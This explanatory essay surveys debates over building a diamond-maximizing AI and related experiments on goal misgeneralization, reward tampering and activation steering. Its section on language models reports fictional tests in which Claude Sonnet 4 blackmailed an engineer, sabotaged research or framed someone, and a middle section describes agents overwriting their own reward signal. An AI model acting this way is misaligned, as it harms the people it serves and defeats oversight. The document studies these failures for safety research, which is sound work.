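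### Paper moons

Byrnes also thought the AI would not deceive itself into believing that it had succeeded, just as a person who loves the moon would not choose to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. To deceive themselves deliberately, the person would first have to think of a plan to do so. They would assign that thought a low value because they now care about the real moon, and the plan does nothing for it. Turner's agent did not rewrite its goal for the same reason.

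A commenter replied that people fail in this way all the time. Some bodybuilders, for instance, inject an oil that makes their arms swell, although the result doesn't even look much like muscle. Similarly, someone who knows the moon only as a white disc overhead will protect anything that looks like one, even a paper disc. Their current values can also keep them from correcting the mistake. If you tell them the real moon is a distant rock, you are asking them to give up something they can easily protect for something they probably can't, and they will judge your suggestion by values that count the paper as a moon.

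Byrnes answered that the commenter was treating several different failures as one. An AI could have the wrong concept from the start, or it could care about the right thing and pursue it badly. He also pointed out that people can care about things they will never perceive, such as the well-being of creatures too far away for any signal to reach them. This answers the claim that one can value only what one sees. But his argument about self-deception assumes that the engineers chose the right concept, because an AI that valued "things that look like diamond" would protect that concept just as firmly.

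### When the concept comes apart

Even the right concept might combine features that don't always occur together. On Earth, a diamond is a carbon crystal that is also hard, usually sparkles and costs a lot. An AI that could turn planets into diamond could make things with only some of these features. A dark slab has the crystal structure without the sparkle, and a planet's worth of diamonds would have hardly any price. The engineers attached the value to all the features together, and nothing in the plan determines which ones keep it. Byrnes admitted this about human flourishing. As the AI learned more, it would decide "somehow or other" what it cared about, and the engineers would have no control over the result.

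Freezing the edit wouldn't necessarily help. If the value stayed attached to the same part of the network while the world model around it changed, Byrnes thought it might end up attached to something random.

He has considered adding a monitor that detects when the AI is in an unfamiliar case and then gives a negative value to whatever plan the AI is considering. If the monitor did this too often, the AI would do nothing. Its programmers would then be tempted to relax the rule until the AI did something useful, without knowing whether the remaining caution was enough. This problem matters less for a diamond maximizer, which could stick to ordinary crystals.

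The monitor could instead stop the AI and leave the decision to people, but they would have to interpret billions of numbers from inside the network. An AI whose goal included asking for guidance could explain the case itself. But the concept of "asking for guidance" can also become ambiguous. The AI would have to decide what it means when its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead, and it would have no further safeguard if it decided wrongly.

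In 2023 Byrnes called his plan mediocre and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future. He was still more hopeful than Soares, who, as Byrnes understood him, saw at least a 90 percent chance that an attempt to give an AI a goal would not come close. By the end of 2025 Byrnes was less comfortable with the plan. In *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that such plans have "severe issues" that may have no solution. He disliked how the plan clashed with continuous learning and with the need to extend concepts to new situations, and he was uneasy about giving an AI motives unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. His main alternative was to base an AI's rewards on human social instincts. He thought this alternative had severe issues too, and he had come to see the two plans as points on one spectrum.

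When he revised his introductory series on the subject in January 2026, he still thought the plan might turn out all right, as far as he knew, though he was mildly sceptical. He also added a warning about relying on tools that read an AI's network. Given enough time, people might understand any one entry in a learned world model, but there could be millions of them, and they would keep changing as the AI learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to check them could lose out to a less careful one. This is a problem for his plan, because a check made on the day of the edit might no longer be valid a month later.

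### A sense of taste for diamond

John David Pressman's proposal starts from a point he found missing in Arbital's account of ontology identification, which is that animals already have a version of the problem. They need fat and sugar but can't define either, and they solve this with tongues and noses that detect the substances chemically. Pressman points out that people have become very good at faking sights and sounds, and that films and games have replaced a good deal of real visual experience. People have had much less success faking food, where real sugar and fat are still the main ingredients.

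Pressman therefore suggests giving a diamond-seeking robot something like a tongue, a sensor that tests the material itself. The robot would learn its idea of diamond from what the sensor detects. It would learn to tell a diamond from a picture of one, because licking a screen would not set off the sensor. He firmly rejects the simpler plan of taking a concept from a pretrained network and having the robot maximize its sensory experience of that concept.

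The sensor would have to be hard to fool. Jewellers identify diamonds with a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat, but moissanite, a different crystal made of silicon and carbon, can pass as diamond on many of these probes. Pressman accepts that any sensor can be fooled. He wants one that is hard enough to fool that the agent will have matured by the time it is able to.

Taste also works better for food than for diamonds. An animal uses up its food by eating it, so it has to find more. A robot could lick the same diamond forever and collect a reward each time. Trainers could reward only the first contact with each stone, but the robot might then break one stone into ten. If it had to consume its diamonds, it would never build up a large stock. Pressman wrote that rewarding accumulation, and connecting taste to plans for transforming the universe, would take "a bunch of clever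 thinking". He didn't attempt it, so the proposal doesn't explain how to get from recognizing diamond to maximizing it.

### A feedback loop instead of a search

A perfect sensor would still send its signal to a computer. Pressman argues that an agent that searches for the most effective way to increase its reward will always find the place where the reward is recorded, such as a location in a chip's memory. Overwriting the recorded reward is easier than finding diamonds. He expects the agent to do this however carefully the designers define the goal, because the immediate cause of the reward is always in the agent's hardware.

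He would therefore avoid building a search for maximum reward. He prefers a feedback loop in which each reward changes the agent a little, and the changed agent then acts in ways that affect its later rewards. His example of such a loop is boredom. He suggests that boredom is more likely part of how the brain learns than the result of comparing experiences with a stored concept of boredom. It pushes people to explore when they are no longer taking in much that is useful. Similarly, he expects the goal of a finished diamond maximizer to come from how the whole system works, with no single part containing the goal "maximize diamonds".

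Pressman expects that by the time such an agent could take control of its own reward signal, it would have developed aims that would make it refuse. Like Steiner, he compares this to people avoiding heroin, even though evolution didn't prepare them for it. But he notes that many people took heroin when it was new, and that societies needed time to develop defences against it. The first AI that could control its own rewards might get only one chance to learn.

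The loop could also drift away from diamonds. An agent can learn something useful at almost any moment, but it may rarely find a diamond. If training rewarded one discovery a minute and one diamond an hour, it would strengthen the agent's interest in discovery 60 times as often as its interest in diamonds. Pressman thinks an agent that keeps improving itself will tend to come to value intelligence unless its designers keep the two rates similar. But he says that correcting the drift completely would turn the loop back into a search, and the agent would again have a reason to seize its reward signal. He doesn't say how much correction would be enough.

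### A planner with a place for the goal

In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter argued that language models had already removed most of the difficulty. GPT-4 could define diamond and describe its crystal structure, its optical properties, the isotopes of carbon and many related facts. A planner might represent the world in a completely different way, but the commenter expected only one good translation between that representation and this large network of human facts. Physicists can recover Newton's laws from more advanced theories, for example, because both give nearly the same results for large, slow objects.

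The commenter then sketched a definition of the goal for specialists to complete. It counts the moles of carbon in diamond crystals, using pessimistic estimates where there is doubt. Carbon-12 and carbon-13 count in any proportion, but carbon-14 may not exceed some multiple of its usual share on Earth. Atoms too close to a surface or a flaw in the crystal don't count. The agent subtracts the diamond that would have existed if it had shut down as soon as it was created. A crystallographer, a geologist, a jeweller and an AI that isn't trying to maximize diamond could help find mistakes.

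The subtraction would not affect a planner's choices. Suppose one plan leads to 1,000 moles of diamond, another leads to 900, and 400 would exist without the agent. The scores are 600 and 500, so the first plan still scores 100 higher. No plan can change the 400, because it is the amount that would exist if the agent never acted. The pessimistic estimates matter more, since they remove some of the advantage of plans that score well only because the planner is unsure what they would produce.

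The commenter admitted that training an AI with this definition as its reward could still go wrong, because the AI might learn to exploit errors in how the trainers estimated the reward. Someone replied that it would be fairly easy to wrap a language model in a system that increased the number of diamonds "in familiar contexts", but that maximizing diamonds in unfamiliar contexts seemed harder. This critic understood the harder problem to be the one MIRI cared about.

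The commenter asked which part of the proposal worked only in familiar contexts, since most of it was crystallography. The commenter also suggested building a practical approximation of AIXI, which would not need training to give it the goal. It would update its hypotheses about the world roughly by the rules of probability, and it could use a language model as a tool. Like AIXI, it would have an explicit place for a utility function, where the designers would put the definition of diamond.

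The commenter is right about the definition, since a carbon crystal in a distant galaxy has the same structure as one on Earth, however strange the factory that made it. Translating the definition into the planner's own ontology is the doubtful step, because people wrote everything a language model has read about diamond. As with the structural search that Christiano and colleagues considered, the translation might pick out what people would call diamond, which differs from actual diamond in exactly the unfamiliar cases the critic had in mind. Requiring a match at the level of atoms and bonds might rule out the wrong translation, but only if the planner's model represented atoms and bonds.

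## What have experiments with trained agents shown?

No one has trained an agent to maximize diamonds. Researchers have tested individual steps of a training story like Turner's, mostly in video games, where they can move the supposed goal and see whether the agent follows it.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent rewarded for reaching one thing may learn to pursue something else that always came with it during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

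Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The levels varied too much for the agent to memorize a route, but in training the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

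To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have been wrong.

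An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. The result supports Soares's prediction that a robot rewarded near diamonds could come to want something else. The experiment also supports Turner's use of contrast cases. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with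 them at varying positions within only the last fifth.

A similar experiment with a mouse in a maze was less encouraging. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear in a larger area during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

These agents learned to see and act from rewards alone, so they had no concept of a coin or of cheese when training began. Turner's robot has an advantage over them because it starts with a pretrained concept of diamond that rewards can strengthen. The experiments show what can happen without pretraining, but not how much pretraining would help.

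Langosco and colleagues also tested which proxy an agent picks up. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from how the network learns. A robot trained on clear, colourless diamonds might likewise learn to pursue things that look like diamonds, unless the contrast cases included colourless fakes.

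In the other experiment, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. This is a small version of Soares's worry that an agent trained on hard tasks will come to want whatever helped it complete them.

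### When the cases that matter are rare

Although a few contrast cases were enough in the 2 percent result, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that they may not always be. Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese lies outside the corner in a fraction ε of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of at least 1 − ε. If ε is one in a thousand, that is at least 99.9 percent of what a perfect cheese-seeker gets, so training that only gets close to the best possible average may never correct the mouse's behavior.

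The paper's remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. Let V\*(θ) be the best reward possible in maze θ and V(π, θ) the reward that an agent with behaviour π expects there. The difference between them is the agent's regret. Training then looks for the π that minimizes

max over θ of [ V\*(θ) − V(π, θ) ]

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in most mazes, but 1 in any maze where it never reaches the cheese. Its worst-case regret is therefore 1, however rare such mazes are, while the cheese-seeker's is 0. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is close enough to the minimum can't have misgeneralized in this way.

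This would strengthen the contrast-case stage of Turner's story, since trainers could concentrate on the scenes where the robot does worst. But the maximum covers only situations that the training environment can produce. A simulator with sapphires and chairs can expose an interest in gems or in objects generally, but not a preference that would show up only when the agent can turn planets into diamond.

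Another complication is that Turner's curriculum trains the robot in stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this general kind of training. It tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether the way an agent was trained can be used to predict its behaviour there. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages with different goals shape an agent's eventual behaviour. Turner expected his curriculum to strengthen the diamond shard more than anything else, but that expectation is still based mainly on his theory of how rewards work.

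### The cheese inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has an internal motive of the sort Turner calls a shard. Turner supervised a project that looked for one, described in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The project examined a 3.5-million-parameter network from the earlier maze experiments. During the network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares.

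In about 5,000 new mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore predict its choice correctly that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 percent of the time, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

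The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. A mouse that cared only about the length of the walk would not be drawn to cheese just because it was close by on the other side of a wall. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. This fits Turner's view that motives depend on the situation, although their model for predicting the choice was still wrong more than one time in six.

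The researchers then examined the network's internal activity, which about halfway through takes the form of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese. To check that these channels affected the network's choices, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry other information.

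The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that nobody had found. With any of these methods, it was hard to steer the mouse to places far from the path to the top right corner.

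For a training story, this is evidence that ordinary rewards can create an identifiable internal target that guides decisions. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's plan of editing how much an AI values a concept. The edit to channel 55 changed where the network located the cheese and left its interest in cheese alone. Another edit looks more like a change of motive. The researchers recorded the network's activity a with and without cheese at the start of a maze, and added a multiple α of the difference:

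a′ = a + α · (a_cheese − a_no cheese)

With α = −1, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. But at the starting square, this subtraction gives exactly the activity the network would have had with no cheese in the maze, and the edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Setting α = +1 had no effect on the mouse's pursuit of cheese, although one might have hoped it would make the mouse want cheese more.

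A similar edit for the top right corner had the opposite effect. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Byrnes's engineers would need to be able to both strengthen and weaken an interest, and the edits to this network worked in at most one direction for each goal. The network was also small and contained an easily readable map. Finding the representation of diamond in a far more capable agent's world model would be much harder.

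### Diamonds in Minecraft

Some trained agents can obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Players have to chop wood, make increasingly advanced tools, and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to obtain diamonds without human recordings or a specially designed curriculum. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

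DreamerV3 has three neural networks. The world model compresses what the agent sees into a short code and predicts how the code and the rewards will change after each action. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of about 16 steps, less than a second of play, with the critic estimating all the reward after that.

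In each game, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, starting with a log and ending with a diamond. It also gets 0.01 for each heart of health it regains and a penalty of 0.01 for each it loses. All ten agents trained this way found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. By the end of training, they found a diamond in 0.4 percent of games and scored an average of 9.1 points per game. Diamonds therefore supplied about 0.004 points per game, less than 0.05 percent of the reward.

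A diamond maximizer would keep pursuing diamonds after the first, but this agent gets no reward for a second one in the same game. It also discounts future rewards by 0.3 percent per step, while Yudkowsky's utility function has no such discount. At that rate, a diamond 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for about 5 percent as much as one the agent could get immediately.

Even without these features, the agent's success would not reveal its goal. It might be pursuing diamonds, the next item on the list, or a higher number in one of the inventory slots it can see. All three goals lead to the same actions until the agent gets its first diamond. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt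 had earlier proved that a robustly capable agent must have learned how its environment works, but the paper points out that their theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Skill at finding diamonds is therefore evidence that the agent has a good world model, but not that it wants diamonds.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the successor, Dreamer 4, whose training comes closer to the order of events in Turner's story. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as "mine log" and "mine diamond". Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning inside its own world model, and it does not play the real game until it is tested.

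In that last stage, the main network stays frozen. Rewards change only two small networks that read its output, one to choose actions and one to estimate their value. This resembles how the toy agent strengthened links from existing concepts to actions. This training raised the share of games in which the agent made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, from 16.9 to 29 percent. It raised the share in which the agent got a diamond from zero to 0.7 percent, or 7 games in 1,000.

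The result supports Turner's assumption that an agent can learn most of what it needs by prediction before it receives any rewards. Among agents trained by imitation alone, one that started from this video model made an iron pickaxe more often than one that started from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text (16.9 versus 11.2 percent).

Dreamer 4 provides little evidence that diamonds can become an agent's own goal, because people supply its goals one task at a time. During the test, it follows a fixed script that calls for 10 logs, then 20 planks, then a crafting table. After 24 such instructions, the last one is to mine diamonds without limit. The same network would collect coal if the script called for it.

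Minecraft also avoids the main difficulty of Yudkowsky's problem. The game's software labels each diamond as a diamond, so a programmer can count the diamonds with a line of code. In this respect the game is like the universe of classical atoms in which AIXI-atomic would have worked.

### Training that carries over in language models

A training story also needs an interest learned in one setting to carry over to very different ones. The best recent evidence on this comes from language models and concerns ethical behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In fictional tests, the model acted as an autonomous agent and could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. It did one of these things in 22 percent of cases.

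The researchers first trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. They also tried conversations in which a person faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, each about as long as a short word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
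| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on near copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on the advice conversations did better on the audits, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of those conversations mattered a great deal. The researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, and misbehaviour was 19 percent without that step. Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near copies of the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from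 its training.

This result counts against a simple version of the contrast-case stage. A robot could learn to choose diamonds over sapphires in every training scene without acquiring an interest in diamonds that works in other situations. The result also suggests that an agent that already understands language might learn a more general interest from text about why someone would want diamonds. Turner's story lacks this remedy, since his robot gets rewards and penalties but no reasons. The suggestion extrapolates from results about ethics to a goal about diamonds, and the researchers don't fully understand why their methods work.

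In one of the tests, the model also misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. After further training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. Turner had left open how a shard could become connected to an agent's model of itself, and in these models the connection was only partial.

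Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether good behaviour lasts through later training. They trained some copies of a smaller model on documents about the constitution and examples of good answers, then put all the copies through reinforcement learning. The copies that behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better afterwards. This only weakly supports the step in which an early motive survives a long curriculum, because the later rewards were also for avoiding harm, whereas Turner's robot would be rewarded for chess, mazes and the pursuit of power. A closer test would train a model to care about something, reward it for unrelated skills for a long time, and then let it choose its own further training.

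## Is maximizing diamonds the right thing to test?

Yudkowsky asked for a program that makes about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Turner's agent would not meet that standard even if it kept its interest in diamonds through all of its training, because it would also spend resources on power, games and other interests. Soares thinks such an agent misses the point of the problem, while Turner thinks MIRI chose the wrong problem.

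### Steering in any direction at all

Soares described the problem as building an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, even if it runs on an impossible computer in an unrealistically simple world. He thinks anyone who solved even this version would have learned something significant about directing a mind at targets in general. An AI that makes a little diamond would not count as a solution. Neither would one that probably makes a decent amount but spends much of its resources on other things, though he granted that the second would be more progress.

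He had explained the reasoning with an analogy in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, written at the end of 2015. Imagine a civilization that is learning to build rockets but has no calculus and no theory of gravity. Before it plans a trip to the Moon, it should work out how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. An engineer might object that nobody launches rockets from cannons. But Newton's physics gives the answer in one line (the calculation is not in the essay):

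v = √(gR) ≈ 7.9 kilometres per second

Here g is the strength of gravity at the surface, R is the Earth's radius, and the cannonball leaves horizontally. Satellites in low orbits travel at nearly this speed, so the answer is useful even though the Earth is not perfectly round and has air.

Soares's counterpart to the cannonball was the diamond problem. He wrote that if people could program a hugely powerful computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible, they would have finished a large share of alignment research. He thought it is harder to learn to steer a rocket confidently in some direction than to learn, after that, to reach a particular spot on the Moon.

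The analogy works because the same laws govern cannonballs and rockets. Soares and his critics disagree partly about whether one theory covers both ideal agents and trained neural networks.

### The goal slot

Soares has also described alignment as largely about making cognition "aimable" at all. Some readers thought he meant that any practical AI will have a "goal slot", a distinct part that holds its goal and that the rest of the AI serves. The difficulty would then be putting the right goal in the slot. AIXI has such a slot, since its formula has a place for the reward.

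Soares rejected this reading in a 2023 MIRI post. He expects the first AIs to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no goal slot. Giving an AI even a rough one that survives reflection would require a mastery of cognition that he thinks people are very unlikely to reach if they simply try to build a mind. He thinks a superintelligence would eventually reorganize itself and act as if it had a particular goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

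He complained that people kept answering the diamond problem with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. In his view, such an AI would still have no stable goal.

A stable goal can involve more than one substance. In a discussion of Soares's post, someone imagined an AI that tries to make water and then learns that the hydrogen in water can be light or heavy. Two parts of the AI might disagree about which kind is real water and keep undoing each other's work. Or the AI might settle on making only heavy water, or a mix of 90 percent heavy and 10 percent light. The commenter understood Soares to mean that capable agents tend to stop working against themselves, which allows either of the last two outcomes. By this standard, an agent that made diamonds and staples in fixed proportions would have a stable goal, even though its designers had asked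 only for diamonds.

Making an AI aimable involves both keeping its goal fixed, which is the difficulty Soares emphasized in 2023, and connecting that goal to something in the world. Yudkowsky's reduced problem, the unreflective diamond maximizer, tests only the connection, because nothing can alter the maximizer's goal slot.

One commenter doubted that a permanent goal slot is realistic. They expected AIs to have temporary ones, as when a walking robot sets the subgoal "left foot forward" to coordinate its limbs. They thought a top-level slot that nothing below it could change rarely works.

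### Becoming less confused

Defenders of the problem don't want anyone to build a diamond maximizer. In a 2023 online discussion, an engineer asked why anyone would tell an AI to maximize diamonds when they could give it small jobs, such as planning the layout of a synthesis plant, ordering the equipment, and emptying and cleaning a particular machine. A defender of MIRI's view replied that MIRI imagines a sane developer would work this way, using the weakest AI that could do each job.

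On this account, a solution would show that researchers had become less confused about how minds pursue goals in the real world. They might then be able to build powerful systems from parts they could analyse, test and limit. The defender thought the engineer's approach would not be enough by itself, because other people would eventually run much stronger systems and some of those people would misjudge the risk.

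The engineer and the critic thus agreed about how to make diamonds today. Someone else in the discussion called this kind of work "usable and robust tool construction" and said it did not involve giving an AI values.

### Objections to the pure maximizer

Turner told Soares that he had never claimed to solve the maximization problem, and repeated that he considers a pure maximizer "anti-natural". That view follows fairly directly from shard theory, which implies that training on varied tasks leaves an agent with many interests.

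He also disputed that a proposal has to explain how the finished mind works. Recommending deep learning for recognizing images is good advice, even from someone who can't say what the network will look like inside or how to write its features by hand. But developers can test an image recognizer on thousands of new images and correct it. They could not do the same with an AI that had already taken control of its own training, so they would need stronger reasons to trust the method in advance.

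Turner's other complaint was that unlimited computing power encourages people to imagine an agent that scores every possible plan and takes the best, which makes any flaw in the scoring dangerous. Unlimited computing power allows such a search but doesn't require it. The applicant who wanted to test every possible machine also considered stopping at the first one that reached 80 percent of the physical maximum. The goal of making as much diamond as possible is a stronger reason to search every plan, since any plan the agent doesn't examine might be better than the one it has.

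Another critic said that nobody had demonstrated even one real system that robustly maximizes a fixed utility function, whether or not anyone chose the function. A commenter on Soares's post responded to the possible counterexample of chess programs by saying that it is easy to make an AI that knows only chess, but very hard to make one that knows the world and consistently cares only about chess. If pure maximizers are impractical for any goal, the failure to design one for diamonds may be due mostly to the difficulty of building maximizers.

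*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives a reason to expect few AIs with a goal slot. An AI that could pursue any goal put in its slot would have to keep information that might be useful for other goals, while an AI trained for one task can specialize. Training a whole network for its task also generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. Soares agrees that training won't produce a goal slot by default. He concludes that aiming an AI is hard, whereas Belrose and Pope conclude that designers shouldn't look for a slot.

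Belrose and Pope illustrate their view with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Evolution can't select between the two, and they think it doesn't need to. They argue that training, likewise, only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This standard is sensible for a frog because it can't make dots. But a maximizer that wanted as many dots as possible could make them, and would soon fill its surroundings with dots that weren't flies.

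In another of their examples, a hospital system generates plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect the system, given enough plans, to choose something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrator, because training on past cases wouldn't lead the classifier to give blackmail an extreme score. The example is somewhat reassuring about scheming, but it also supports MIRI's view that aiming an AI at a goal is hard, since the patient never gets the operation.

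One commenter thought it would be very dangerous to learn how to aim an AI before knowing a good goal for it, because people would try more and more ambitious "limited" goals until one went wrong. Someone replied that the same knowledge would let people build AIs with limited impact and gain time. Another commenter argued that an AI nobody could aim would drift from goal to goal and never take over. Others answered that it might settle on a goal of its own.

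Christiano doubts that maximizing diamond is much easier than the real problem. If he is right, the diamond problem is a poor stepping stone, because an intermediate problem should be easier than the one it leads to. But Yudkowsky's main claim would then be stronger, since removing the complexity of human values would have removed little of the difficulty.

### Some diamonds, many diamonds, or nearly all

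People in this debate often have different targets in mind when they talk about an AI that makes diamonds.

| Target | Proposals that aim at it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Some diamonds in familiar settings | The engineer's factory jobs; a language model inside a planning system | Skill at tasks that people can check |
| Many diamonds in unfamiliar settings | Turner's training story; Byrnes's plan to edit the value of a concept | A goal that still refers to diamond in new situations and survives learning and reflection |
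| Nearly as many as physics allows | Yudkowsky's original problem; AIXI with a diamond count; the search through every possible machine | All of the above, with almost nothing spent on other interests |

Pressman defined the task as having the most diamonds at every moment, indefinitely, without discounting the future. But his feedback loop could drift towards other interests, so his method is closer to "many diamonds" than his definition is.

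An agent with several interests may or may not make close to the maximum amount of diamond. Suppose an agent has 100 units of matter and can turn each into one unit of diamond (D) or one unit of staples (S). It gives diamonds a weight of 0.4 and staples a weight of 0.6.

| Utility function | Diamonds made | Staples made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 D + 0.6 S | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4 ln D + 0.6 ln S | 40 | 60 |
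| 0.4 D + 0.6 ln S | 98.5 | 1.5 |

The logarithm, ln, means that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If neither interest has such diminishing returns, the agent puts all the matter into the one with the larger weight. If both do, it divides the matter between them. If only staples do, it soon has enough staples and puts the rest of the matter into diamonds.

The outcome therefore depends on the shape of each interest as well as its strength. Turner's lotteries reward the robot for gambling on a larger expected number of diamonds, which pushes its interest in diamonds towards the straight-line form. If they affected only that interest, the robot might come close to Yudkowsky's target, but if they pushed all its interests towards that form, it might make no diamonds at all. The training also might not carry over to choices about whole planets, which would be very unlike the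 lotteries.

Reflection might also narrow an agent's interests. One commenter suggested that an AI with a strong preference for simple accounts of its own values could start with a jumble of values that mostly favoured diamonds and become a pure diamond maximizer. Without that preference, it would probably keep a complicated utility function and still make a lot of diamond. Another commenter replied that designers couldn't choose whether to include such a preference, because it would emerge from training, if at all.

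### Does the difficulty carry over to weaker goals?

Yudkowsky inferred from the diamond problem that alignment would be hard even without complicated values. But even if it's hard to make nearly all the diamond that physics allows, that doesn't by itself show that a less ambitious goal is hard, just as the difficulty of building the fastest possible car doesn't show that cars are hard to build. Whether the inference holds depends on which obstacles remain when the goal is less ambitious.

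If the goal is to make many diamonds in unfamiliar settings, the agent no longer has to care only about diamonds. It still needs a concept that identifies carbon crystals made in ways nobody has seen, and it has to keep caring about them as it learns. Ontology identification and stability under reflection therefore remain problems, and Yudkowsky's inference holds for this goal. The inference is weak when the goal is only to make some diamonds in familiar settings, because people can test each stone and correct the machine.

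The easy cases might also become harder. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's language models are helpful because they learned by imitating people. It predicts that future AI will rely on reinforcement learning, with reward functions written in code, and that "literal genie" failures will return, with AI following its instructions to the letter and ignoring common sense. This forecast is about systems built differently, so it doesn't refute the engineer's plan for current ones.

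What developers want from AI mostly resembles the middle target. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes a path to safety that depends on having enough control over AIs' motivations and options to make use of their labour. This doesn't require an AI to maximize anything, but it does require the AI to keep behaving well in new situations.

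An AI trusted with people's safety may also have to pursue its goal more consistently than one that makes diamonds. An agent that spent 1 percent of its time on games could still make about 99 percent as many diamonds. In Anthropic's tests, a 1 percent misbehaviour rate meant that one case in a hundred involved something like blackmail or sabotage. An AI could therefore pass a test for making many diamonds and still be too unreliable to trust with people's safety.

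We also can't infer from the diamond problem how likely an ordinary training method is to fail. One commenter on Soares's post doubted there was strong reason to believe any particular plan would work, but was more optimistic than people who put the chance of disaster at 99 percent or more. An unsolved theoretical problem is much better evidence for the commenter's pessimism about plans than for a 99 percent chance of disaster. Soares replied that on this question one could "maybe get one nine", or about 90 percent confidence, and that he doubted one could get three. He wrote that his greater confidence in disaster came from the number of separate ways things could go wrong.
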